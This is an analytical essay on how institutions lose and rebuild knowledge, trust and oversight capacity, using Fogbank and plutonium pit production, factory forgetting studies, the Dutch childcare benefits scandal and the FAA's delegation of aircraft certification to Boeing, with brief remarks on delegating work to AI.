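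In March 2007 staff found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. The NNSA declared a "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for its laboratories and factories, but it still missed its September deadline. The first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late.

GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million, excluding the new factory. This includes $22 million for solving the production problems and $23 million for eventually developing a substitute. The other $24 million kept the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles the warheads, on stand-by for a year, partly to maintain its technicians' skills. Some sources give a total of $92 million, but that figure counts the substitute twice.

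Both lost knowledge and poor management contributed to the Fogbank delay. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which objected to politicians using Fogbank to argue for new weapons and facilities, reads GAO's findings as evidence of poor planning and managerial incompetence. GAO does observe that the factory's delay matches the programme's delay almost exactly. But the late opening did so much damage only because there was a skill to relearn. The NNSA had allowed two years for that, which was roughly right, since the factory started around spring 2006 and the agency approved a working process in 2008. Better managers would still have needed those two years, but would have fitted them into the schedule.

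### The impurity that nobody had noticed

Los Alamos National Laboratory explained the bad batches in a 2009 article, quoted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The new staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, and their Fogbank was purer than their predecessors'. But the material needed an impurity that the old method had left in. The original makers had not known it was essential, so they had never measured it, controlled it or written it down. Once investigators understood its role, staff could add the right amount and monitor it.

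This is close to Collins's unrecognised knowledge, except that success depended on the old equipment, which happened to clean the ingredients imperfectly, and not really on the workers' knowledge or skill. Veterans would have gone on making good Fogbank in the old factory, but in the new one they would probably have failed in the same way as the newcomers. Interviewing retiring staff, the usual remedy for lost institutional memory, would not have helped.

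Continuous production might have revealed the cause. If the old factory had kept running and its managers had improved the purification, the quality would have dropped soon afterwards and staff would have known where to look. After more than ten years without production, the building, equipment, staff and safety rules had all changed, and any of them could have been to blame. The Finnish accountants also had to discover a step nobody knew about, but they could compare their results with software that was still installed.

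The NNSA eventually knew more about Fogbank than the people who first made it. Relearning a process can lead to a better understanding of it because newcomers have to ask why each step is there, although they may ask only when something fails.

GAO describes the opposite problem in the refurbishment of another weapon, the B61 bomb, where a written requirement remained in force after the reason for it had gone. The NNSA tested one of the bomb's plastics against military requirements from the 1960s, found that it did not meet them, and spent $11 million trying and failing to develop a replacement. But the armed forces no longer used the weapon in the conditions those requirements covered. They should have reviewed the requirement in 2001 or 2002, but did not change it until March 2006. The NNSA then went back to the original plastic. It no longer made that plastic, but could salvage enough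 from dismantled bombs because the government had cut the number needing refurbishment by about two-thirds.

### Plutonium pits since 1989

The pit is the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. Between 1952 and 1989, the Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado made most of the pits still in the American stockpile. Its staff kept far better records than the makers of Fogbank. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) reports that hundreds of boxes of reports, laboratory notebooks, procedures and drawings survive in a vault in Denver. Yet restarting pit production has taken much longer than restarting Fogbank production. Los Alamos made about 30 pits from 2007 until the early 2010s and then stopped again.

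The current plan is for 80 pits a year, 30 from Los Alamos and 50 from a new plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina (GAO, *NNSA Does Not Have a Comprehensive Schedule or Cost Estimate*, 2023). The law required at least 10 pits in fiscal year 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. When The Washington Times (2025) asked whether the agency had met the requirement, a spokesman declined to say, citing classification. In April 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Congress that Los Alamos had "just begun" production, according to Salem (2026) in *EnergySec*. Salem also reports goals of 100 pits during the present administration and 80 a year by 2030.

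The second goal looks out of reach. Defense Daily reported in January 2023 that Savannah River would reach 50 pits a year in about 2036, six years after the legal deadline for 80. SRS Watch (2026), a campaign group that monitors the site, says GAO's latest assessment puts the start of operations there in 2035. In that case, Los Alamos would have to make more than two and a half times its planned output to meet the goal.

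Nobody has published a reliable total cost for pit production. GAO asked the NNSA for an estimate covering the programme's whole life and reports that, as of April 2026, the agency had not produced one that met GAO's standards. The agency also lacked the master schedule for plutonium work that GAO had called for in 2020, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026). The figure of more than $30 billion in GAO's *Assessments of NNSA Major Projects* (2026) covers all 28 of the agency's large construction projects, and pit production is only part of that total.

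Forgetting does not explain all of this. Most of the reported delays concern buildings, designs and budgets, and outsiders cannot tell how much faster the work would go if the Rocky Flats staff were still available. At Y-12 in the 1990s, the contractor stopped all work after an error, and some processes did not restart for ten years. Y-12 National Security Complex's *Y-12 entered the 1990s and encountered major difficulties* (2012) attributes the delay mainly to the effort of learning to follow exact, fully documented procedures and proving to overseers that staff could do so consistently. The staff still knew how to make things when the stoppage began, but others had lost confidence that they could do it safely. Even so, their skills could fade during such a long stoppage.

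### How fast does a factory forget?

Economists have measured forgetting in more ordinary factories, where they can count the hours of labour that go into each ship or aircraft. These hours usually fall as a factory gains experience. To allow for forgetting, researchers assume that some of the experience wears off every month:

E(next month) = (1 − δ) × E(this month) + units built this month

Here E is the stock of experience, counted in units built, and δ is the depreciation rate, the share of experience lost each month. Suppose a factory has just built its hundredth aircraft and has lost no experience so far, and each doubling of experience cuts the labour per aircraft by 20%. The factory then builds nothing for a year.

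| Depreciation per month | Experience left after a year | Labour for the next aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 aircraft | Unchanged |
| 4% | 61 aircraft | 17% more |
| 25% | 3 aircraft | About three times as much |

The middle row is close to Benkard's estimate for the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner, in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000). When Lockheed cut production in the mid-1970s, the labour per aircraft rose again, which a simple learning curve can't explain. Benkard also found that experience with one version carried over only partly to the next.

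The bottom row comes from a 1990 study by Argote, Beckman and Epple of the Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels that American yards built by the thousand in the Second World War. At that rate, a yard would lose 97% of its experience in a year. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used the original records in the National Archives and found much slower forgetting, possibly none. His data let him account for changes in the types of ship each yard built. That adjustment probably matters a lot, because a yard that switches to an unfamiliar ship needs more hours for a while, which can look like forgetting in cruder data.

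Lockheed's figures could have a similar weakness. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes two economists, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, who had analysed costs at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s and seen what happens on an assembly line when production slows. They asked whether workers really forget or other disruptions slow them down. For example, if managers lay some people off and move others to new stations, each aircraft will take more hours to build even if everyone remembers their old job perfectly.

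If the equation is right, skill lasts only if practice continues. A factory that builds two aircraft a month and loses 4% of its experience each month will settle at a stock of experience equivalent to 50 aircraft, however many it has built in its history. If it halves its output, the stock gradually falls to 25 and each aircraft takes 25% more labour. But the equation has no threshold beyond which the loss becomes permanent, so restoring the old output always restores the old experience, slowly but without hysteresis.

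Applying these rates to a long closure would be risky. At a loss of 4% a month, the experience from building 100 aircraft would shrink within ten years to less than one aircraft's worth, but Benkard measured a company that never stopped building for nearly that long. The equation also assumes that a factory with little experience works slowly and still makes a good product, whereas the staff at Y-12 worked from the records and made a product they couldn't use.

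### What made recovery possible

The Fogbank programme had money and a pilot plant for experiments. It may also have had a little help from veterans, since GAO says that almost all, rather than all, of the experts had gone. But investigators found the impurity by working out why batches failed, and there is no sign that anyone remembered it.

The Navy could also wait for its refurbished warheads because the old ones still worked. It replaced some of their ageing parts and took the first refurbished warheads later than planned. The country has likewise gone for more than 35 years with hardly any new pits because it still has those from Rocky Flats, and the B61 programme could salvage old parts because they last. Most work that people hand to AI has no such reserve. Nobody can stockpile diagnoses or decisions on benefit claims, so a hospital or government office that had to relearn its work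 would keep patients or claimants waiting while it did so, or go on using the system it wanted to drop.

Written records gave the Fogbank team a process to start from. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026), Jason Kritter, who runs the lab's data division for weapons research, writes that the Rocky Flats documents lead to better-informed decisions about pits today. He also stresses mentoring as a way to pass on lessons that manuals and databases don't contain.

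The laboratory now searches its records with an AI tool called Terrier, which covers more than two million documents, some of them handwritten, and answers questions with results from those documents. Terrier's manager, Tiffany Clendenin, says that cataloguing eight decades of papers by hand would have taken one person about 2,000 years. "Most of the people who created that information are no longer here," says Jennifer Roos, the project's technical lead. Terrier should make a new team much less likely to overlook something its predecessors wrote down. It could not have found the impurity, because nobody had written down that it mattered. A small factory that had kept working through the 1990s would have had a better chance of finding it.

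## Trust: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and its aftermath

The staff at Y-12 could relearn how to make Fogbank by experimenting until a batch worked. An institution can't restore trust on its own this way, because it needs the people it harmed to cooperate. The Dutch government has been trying to repair the harm from its childcare benefits scandal since 2020 and has published detailed figures on its progress.

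### How parents became fraud suspects

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs. About 583,000 households received this benefit, according to a 2020 report by the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The tax office paid it in advance and checked later whether parents were entitled to it. Between 2004 and 2019, it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay the money, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Even a missing signature could be enough, according to Statewatch's *Netherlands* (2021). Families lost their homes and marriages broke up. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, though that figure does not show how many were removed because of the tax office's actions.

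Much of the harm came from the law, which the tax office and the country's highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, read as all or nothing. In an invented example, a family's childcare cost €12,000 a year, of which the state paid €10,000. If the parents could document only €1,500 of their €2,000 share, they had to repay the full €10,000. The court abandoned this reading in October 2019.

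Officials made matters worse by stopping payments without looking at the individual case, demanding too many documents, failing to ask for a missing one, and refusing the benefit over the slightest irregularity. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) lists these practices as the government's criteria for recognising victims.

The automated part was a model that the tax office introduced in 2013. It scored applications for risk, and officials checked the riskiest by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobe Machines* (2021) criticises the model as a black box that gave officials a score without the reasons for it. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, as Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) confirms. The data protection authority found the use of this indicator unlawful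 and discriminatory, because the benefit depends on lawful residence, not nationality. The tax office shut the model down in July 2020.

The scandal began before the algorithm that people sometimes blame for it. Van der Grient and Kay (2021), in *Behoeftenonderzoek onder mogelijk gedupeerden van de kinderopvangtoeslag*, surveyed 1,085 parents who had come forward as possible victims. At least 35% said the tax office had first demanded money back before 2010, years before the algorithm existed. The algorithm influenced whom officials checked, and so helped to decide who suffered. But under a proportionate law, a wrongly flagged parent would only have had to spend an afternoon on paperwork. Shutting the algorithm down also did nothing for families already in debt.

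A parliamentary inquiry published its report, "Unprecedented Injustice", in December 2020. According to the trade publication Nextens, it found that the cabinet, parliament, two ministries, the courts and the tax office had all failed. Van Dam (2020), the inquiry's chair, said in *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* that ministers and senior officials had had several chances to prevent, reduce or repair the harm. The government resigned on 15 January 2021. A second inquiry concluded in 2024 that "a government that does not see people loses trust".

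### Six years of repair

To get money to parents quickly, the cabinet promised every victim at least €30,000. By the end of 2025, the government had fully assessed almost 70,000 applicants and recognised 43,753 victims, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of answers to parliamentary questions. About a third of those victims, 14,805 parents, were recognised in a full assessment after a quick first check had turned them away. The average payment after a full assessment was about €40,400.

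The whole operation had cost €6.9 billion by then, or about €158,000 per recognised victim. Only €1.7 billion of this was basic compensation. The rest paid for things like further damages, private debts and an organisation with 2,320 full-time posts in early 2025. The total budget is now approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

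Even so, the organisation has been slow. Judges ordered it 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it missed that date 14,083 times. Parents can claim penalty payments for the delays, but the Council of State concluded in June 2026 that the payments no longer worked as an incentive. The ministry admits that its system could not cope with so many victims.

More than 20,000 parents have also claimed for further losses, such as lost income or damage to their health. One of the routes for these claims would have taken another 10 to 20 years, so the government is moving parents to faster ones and aims to finish by the end of 2027. It will probably miss that date too. In September 2026, a foundation that handles many of the claims was completing about 300 a month and needed to reach 675 (Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in*, 2026). Each year of delay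 costs about €200 million (Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*, 2026). A court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one victim's children in a judgment published on 25 November 2026 (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti's *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026). If other children win similar cases, the work will grow again.

The harm built up over about 15 years. If the government meets its target, financial repair will have taken about seven years from the cabinet's resignation, roughly half as long. Counting from the resignation, when the state admitted its mistake, understates how long some parents waited. A parent who received the first demand in 2009 will have waited 18 years by the target date. On the old route, the last parents would have waited until at least 2036. Municipal support for families will continue until 2030.

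Compensating parents quickly has also raised doubts about whether all of them were victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). That would be nearly half of all recognised victims. The government calls the report incorrect and incomplete. It says the postal records in question show only that the tax office sent a standard letter, not whether or how a parent replied. It refuses to reassess everyone because it says this would cause great distress and delay. Without a reassessment nobody can settle the dispute, so sceptical taxpayers may keep doubting the compensation even if NRC is wrong.

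### What victims think of the state

In the autumn of 2021, 64% of the parents in Van der Grient and Kay's survey had little or no trust in the government. The 12% who still trusted it were those the affair had harmed least. Some parents no longer dared to apply for benefits, and Van der Grient and Kay warned that parents might want help but refuse it from the government. Trust may have been even lower than the survey found, because the most distrustful parents were probably the least likely to take part. Most of the interviews were telephone calls from staff of the government's own repair organisation, who reached 1,085 of a sample of 10,000.

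Two members of parliament proposed measuring victims' trust every quarter (Azarkan and Van Raan, 2021, in *Motie van de leden Azarkan en Van Raan*), which would have shown whether trust returned as parents received their money. The figures the government gave parliament in March 2026 measure satisfaction instead, and a parent who is satisfied with a polite case worker may still expect the state to cheat them next time. Parents gave the full assessment an average of 7.1 out of 10, but 41% of those who had lodged an objection gave the objection procedure a failing mark.

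Parents' choices may be more informative. Those claiming further damages can use the ministry's website, where they may get an offer within a month, or go to the independent foundation, which takes three times as long and has a waiting list in some regions. Both apply the same principles, but four out of five parents choose the foundation, and this slows down compensation. Distrust of the ministry is an obvious explanation, but the foundation also lets parents tell their story to a person, which many may value for its own sake.

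### Is trust a slow variable?

Among the general public, trust can change quickly. At the start of the Covid pandemic, 69% of the Dutch population trusted the government, but a year and a half later only 29% did (Van der Heijden and Oberman, *A longitudinal study of decreased trust during the corona pandemic*). The scandal peaked in the middle of this period. When a government research institute asked people in 2021 why they had lost confidence in the cabinet, many named the scandal, but many also named the stalled coalition talks (Curaçao Chronicle, *Much less confidence in Dutch politics after allowance scandal, stalling formation*, 2021).

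These figures from *Trust in politicians and parliament in 2025 at lowest level since 2012*, published by the national statistics office (CBS), give the percentage of people aged 15 and over who trust each of several institutions.

| Year | Parliament | Politicians | Civil servants | Local government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 53.2 | 39.7 | 49.7 | 55.1 |
| 2022 | 30.4 | 23.8 | 42.5 | 50.7 |
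| 2023 | 29.0 | 23.8 | 44.0 | 51.5 |
| 2024 | 31.3 | 25.1 | 47.4 | 53.4 |
| 2025 | 24.6 | 21.2 | 47.1 | 54.5 |

Trust in parliament and politicians peaked in 2020, at the start of the pandemic, which makes the later fall look steeper than it should. The scandal probably contributed to the fall, but people seem to be reacting mostly to the politics of the day. If the scandal were the main cause, one might expect trust in civil servants to have fallen most, since tax officials had sent the letters. It fell by only 7 points and had regained well over half of that by 2025, while trust in parliament fell by 23 points and has since fallen further. Trust rose briefly when a new cabinet took office in 2024 and was back at its earlier lows by September 2025, according to DutchNews.nl's *Trust in Dutch politicians and parliament falls to record low*.

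National averages can't show whether individuals change their minds permanently. The sociologists Kiley and Vaisey studied this in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), using an American survey that interviewed the same people three times, two years apart. Suppose someone rates their trust in an institution at 7 and two years later at 3. If people update their views and keep the change, the best guess for the third interview is about 3. If they have a settled view and their answers vary around it, the best guess is about 5, because the first answer is as informative as the second.

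Answers to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour fitted settled views better than lasting change. Most changes in people's answers were temporary or came from imprecise measurement. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on prominent public issues. If this holds for trust in the Netherlands, much of the rise and fall in the polls may be movement around a level that shifts mainly as generations replace one another. But few of the people interviewed can have had an experience like that of the Dutch parents, who had far more reason to change their minds permanently.

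Evidence from East Germany suggests that severe harm by a state does have lasting effects. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) compared areas where the Stasi, the secret police, had recruited more or fewer informers. Its district offices differed in how heavily they recruited, so otherwise similar counties on either side of a district border could have quite different numbers of informers. The researchers used these differences to separate the effect of spying from other regional differences. Long after reunification, people in areas with more informers trusted both strangers and institutions less, had lower incomes and were more exposed to unemployment.

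This is the closest thing to a withdrawal test for trust, because the damage remained after the Stasi ceased to exist in 1990. It does not prove hysteresis, since trust might still be recovering very slowly. The result also depends on neighbouring counties having been otherwise alike. Finally, being betrayed by a friend or colleague differs from receiving an unjust demand for money.

So trust, as polls usually measure it, is closer to a fast variable. The slow variable is what people have learned to expect from dealing with the state, and it matters most among those the state has harmed. Polls could easily show high trust even when these people no longer apply for help.

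### O'Neill's objection

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later work that trust is valuable only when people place it well. She rejects the idea that societies should aim for more trust, since a swindler's victims would have been better off with less. In her view, people should trust those who are honest, competent and reliable, and withhold trust from others. Institutions should therefore try to deserve trust and give people evidence to judge whether they do.

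The Dutch case supports her. Judges and members of parliament trusted the tax office too much for years, and more trust would only have prolonged the harm. In 2021 the victims had good reasons for their distrust. High public trust is also not proof of good performance. At the end of 2022, almost 80% of the Dutch population trusted the judiciary, according to CBS's *Trust in Parliament at 10-year low*, although the inquiry had listed the courts among those that failed. This trust may be reasonable, since judges decide many other kinds of cases.

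O'Neill also suggests that people can show they are trustworthy by making themselves vulnerable, as a shop does when it promises a refund. The penalty payments could have served this purpose if the repair organisation had usually met its deadlines. Meanwhile, the finance ministry has given people new reasons for distrust by not sharing a data vault of sensitive documents with the parliamentary inquiry. An independent investigation is now under way. Sandra Palmen, the minister in charge of the repair, was one of the officials who warned early about the injustice. She concedes that the ministry should have communicated about the vault sooner.

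Misplaced distrust can block the correction of a faulty system, because people who could get a fair hearing do not ask for one. Misplaced trust in AI leads people to give it more work and check it less, as AccComp's accountants did with software that had seemed reliable for years. The two could also reinforce each other, since someone who expects officials to be unfair may prefer to have a machine decide. A government campaign to raise trust in both officials and AI might therefore solve the first problem and worsen the second.

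AI can also change how people place their trust. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. A randomly chosen group saw how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated images. Their trust in news, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung, fell slightly, by 0.1 standard deviations. Yet in the following days they visited the newspaper's website and app 2.5% more often than the control group. Five months later, 1.1% more of them were still subscribers, meaning about a third fewer had cancelled.

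A survey that measured only trust would have shown only damage. In O'Neill's terms, many of these readers may have placed their trust better, because they became warier of news in general and relied more on a source with a reputation to lose. However, the effects were small, and these people already read a serious newspaper. People who don't read one might just stop believing the news.

Unlike newspaper readers, who can also compare papers and cancel a subscription, parents cannot choose another tax office or inspect its risk model. They have to rely on someone who has access to the system and is free to publish its faults. The Dutch data protection authority published the model's faults in 2020, seven years after the tax office started using it.

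## Aircraft certification: taking delegated oversight back from Boeing

The Dutch data protection authority could publish the risk model's faults because its staff did not work for the tax office. In American aviation, the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking, and the regulator, the FAA, lets Boeing's employees approve parts of Boeing's aircraft on its behalf. After two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, the FAA took back some of this authority, but by July 2026 it had returned it to Boeing.

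### Why Boeing's employees act for the regulator

An airliner needs two main approvals before an airline can fly it: a type certificate for the design and an airworthiness certificate for the individual aircraft. Federal law allows the FAA to delegate the tests and inspections behind both to qualified people outside the agency, called designees. The FAA has relied on designees for more than 50 years, but it remains responsible for the result.

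The FAA used to appoint individual engineers as designees. Many already worked for manufacturers, which paid them, but each dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how Boeing came to appoint and manage its own unit of designees, under rules that the FAA adopted in 2005 and phased in over the next four years. Boeing managers now stood between the designees and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions that reached the agency.

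By 2019 Boeing had about 1,500 designees. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators. Of the 45, 24 were engineers, six of them senior, so there were more than 60 designees for every FAA engineer. The FAA had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the work. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

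The review also found that the FAA's engineers may have lacked the technical insight to judge the MAX because they had been so little involved in it. This suggests a loop like the one at AccComp. A regulator that delegates because it is short of experts gives its remaining engineers less practice, and then has more reason to delegate. The 2019 headcount shows that the FAA was short of expertise, but not how much it had lost.

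### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes, a false reading triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots could not keep the nose up.

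In 2013 Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might mean more certification work and more pilot training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a designee approved this. Boeing later told the House committee that its staff had agreed to keep the name MCAS, but the same record shows that they agreed to keep it for internal use.

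At first MCAS worked only in unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In March 2016, after flight tests showed that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and gave it more power over the tail. It did not update the safety assessment, which still covered the high-speed version. Boeing considered high speed the critical case. It also assumed that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because pilots would correct the aircraft's balance each time.

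Boeing already had evidence that pilots might not respond so well. It assumed they would react to a runaway tail surface within four seconds, but one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Several designees knew this, but none told the FAA, because no rule required it. In 2016 another designee asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS kept activating. Boeing made minor adjustments and concluded that the design broke no requirement, and the question never reached the FAA either.

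Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the certification work to Boeing. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks (32%). By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%), leaving its own engineers with 12 tasks instead of 59. The FAA kept the safety documents on MCAS at first but later delegated them too.

Some people at the FAA did know about the redesign, but not those who most needed to.

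| FAA office | Its job on the MAX | What it knew of the 2016 redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Certification Office | Flight tests | Its staff knew, because the redesign affected their tests, but did not tell the other offices |
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Certification and supervision of designees | Found out after the first crash |
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Pilot training | Found out after the first crash, having let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |

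The paperwork would not have helped the second and third offices much. Because the MAX was a modified 737, many of its certification documents were revisions of older ones, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. The FAA received only a summary of the analysis of what could go wrong, just before official flight tests were due to begin, which the Joint Authorities Technical Review considers much too late to influence the design. Its members believe that MCAS would probably have been safer if the FAA had been involved. They knew about the crashes, but an experienced reviewer could have recognized MCAS's dependence on a single sensor as a weakness without that knowledge.

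Investigators disagree less about these events than about their cause. The House report, written by Democratic staff, blames a regulator that had grown too close to Boeing. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement*, two leading Republicans on the same committee said that the FAA had followed its process but that some of the assumptions behind its decisions needed review. The Transportation Department inspector general's audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and that the FAA still misunderstood MCAS. Both views can be correct. Following the process offered little protection, since designees who kept quiet about the ten-second test were still following it.

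Pressure at work may have kept designees quiet too. In Boeing's November 2016 survey, 39% of the designees who responded perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

### The case for delegation

No regulator could employ enough specialists to repeat all of Boeing's work. Replacing the 1,500 designees one for one would have required more than sixty times the office's 24 engineers, although fewer might be enough if designees spend only part of their time on certification. Outsiders would also know less about a new aircraft than the people who had spent years designing it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review says that delegation is common worldwide and gives regulators access to expertise. It concludes that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays sufficiently engaged.

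Flying also became much safer during the decades of delegation. In August 2018 the FAA announced that deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death. A system with extensive delegation can therefore be very safe, but accident statistics cannot show that the later growth of delegation was harmless, just as they cannot show whether the rules on pilots' training work. The American figures also exclude the MAX crashes, because both airlines were foreign. Two months after the second crash, the FAA's acting head was still telling foreign regulators about one death in ten years.

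The accident rate is a fast variable, and it was very low while people who watched the slow variable were worried. In 2015 the inspector general found that the FAA had no comprehensive way to work out how many staff it needed to oversee designees, and that its inspectors often recorded paperwork errors instead of safety problems. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, three unions warned that a planned reorganisation would cut FAA engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%. They objected to replacing early checks with later audits, because by the time an audit found an unsafe design, passengers would already be flying on it. The warning was specific and described the MAX fairly well, though unions also have an interest in their members' jobs.

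But in October 2018, weeks before the first crash, Congress passed a law directing the FAA to reduce certification delays, partly by making full use of its power to delegate.

### Taking the authority back

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, and kept it grounded for 20 months. That year it also stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX, and its own inspectors began to check each plane before delivery. In 2022 it did the same for the 787, after production quality problems.

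These checks test whether a finished aircraft is safe and matches the approved design. They could not have caught MCAS, because MCAS was part of that design. The FAA never withdrew all of Boeing's delegation, and Boeing's designees kept doing certification work for the agency.

Congress changed the rules for delegated certification in December 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* explains that the new law made it illegal to put undue pressure on designees or give them conflicting duties, and repealed two of the 2018 provisions that had encouraged delegation. The law also introduced civil penalties for supervisors who interfered with designees, and required the FAA to approve each designee directly and appoint safety advisers to stay in touch with them (Business Traveler USA, *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform*). This restored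 some of the direct contact with the FAA that designees had lost after 2005.

Congress could change the law quickly, but the FAA still needed people to apply it. In February 2021 the inspector general reported that the agency was still struggling with limited engineering resources and did not yet thoroughly oversee Boeing's designees, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021).

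### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel so that others could repair rivets, and had closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. Nobody recorded that the panel had been opened. In its final report in 2025, the board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and supervision. It also criticised the FAA, whose inspections and audits had not made Boeing fix a recurring problem with how it removed parts.

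Boeing delivered this aircraft in October 2023, when it had no authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX, so the FAA issued the certificate itself. The FAA had regained the formal power to make the last check, but by the time of that check, the cabin lining hid the place where the bolts should have been. To discover that they were missing, an inspector would have had to be in the factory on the right day or notice the gap in Boeing's records.

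The FAA responded by capping Boeing's production of the MAX at 38 a month and sending more inspectors into the factories. But a later audit by the inspector general found weaknesses that limited the FAA's ability to identify and resolve problems in Boeing's production, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*.

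### What the FAA still had

The FAA could take authority back because it had never lost the legal power to do so. The law allows but does not require the FAA to delegate, and an aircraft without a certificate cannot carry passengers.

That let the FAA hold up deliveries, which mattered far more to Boeing than fines did. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle a series of safety cases, and risked another $24 million if it broke its promises. Both sums were small next to its 2018 gross profit of nearly $20 billion. By June 2019 Boeing had missed some of its obligations, but the FAA had not imposed the further penalties. Airlines pay much of an aircraft's price on delivery, so Boeing loses income every week the FAA withholds certificates.

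A regulator can stop an aircraft with only legal power and control over deliveries, but it needs expertise to clear the aircraft to fly again. Without that expertise, it could only ground the MAX indefinitely or take Boeing's word that it was safe. The FAA had inspectors who could check finished aircraft and engineers and test pilots who could examine the revised MCAS, and foreign regulators could review its work. But it was not fully independent of Boeing. Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, which were part of the process for deciding whether the MAX could return to service.

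The FAA was also better equipped for some of this work than for the rest. It could take over inspecting finished aircraft within months because its staff already did similar inspections. Judging how pilots will react to new software takes rarer skills, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA's certification staff included very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together. The FAA can withdraw a company's permission to do this work faster than it can hire those specialists.

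### Giving it back

The FAA began to return authority to issue airworthiness certificates to Boeing on 29 September 2025. At first, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternating weeks for some MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2025) said this would free inspectors to watch production more closely. After eight months of data, the agency reported similar findings on production quality whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. From 20 July 2026, it let Boeing issue certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA, 2026). Funk (2026) reports that the production limit had risen to 47 a month by then.

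Alternating weeks is a sensible design because the two sides check aircraft from the same factories over the same months. This arrangement is close to a withdrawal test for oversight. But Boeing's designees knew that the FAA was comparing their results with its own and that the company's authority depended on the outcome, so they may be less careful once the comparison ends. Similar findings could also mean that both sides miss the same faults, as they might with bolts behind a cabin wall. Moving inspectors to earlier stages of production is a reasonable response, provided that the FAA doesn't later cut their jobs because they are no longer needed for the final check.

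The comparison does not cover design, where the MAX's fatal fault lay. In 2026 the FAA certified two new designs, the MAX-7 and then, in October, the larger 737-10, after years of delay (Holloway, 2026, *FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, clearing way for deliveries*). A long delay may reflect closer scrutiny, but it may also reflect a manufacturer's slowness in fixing its design. The FAA renewed Boeing's overall delegation for three years in May 2025, so it must decide in 2028 whether to renew it again.

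## Outside oversight of AI companies

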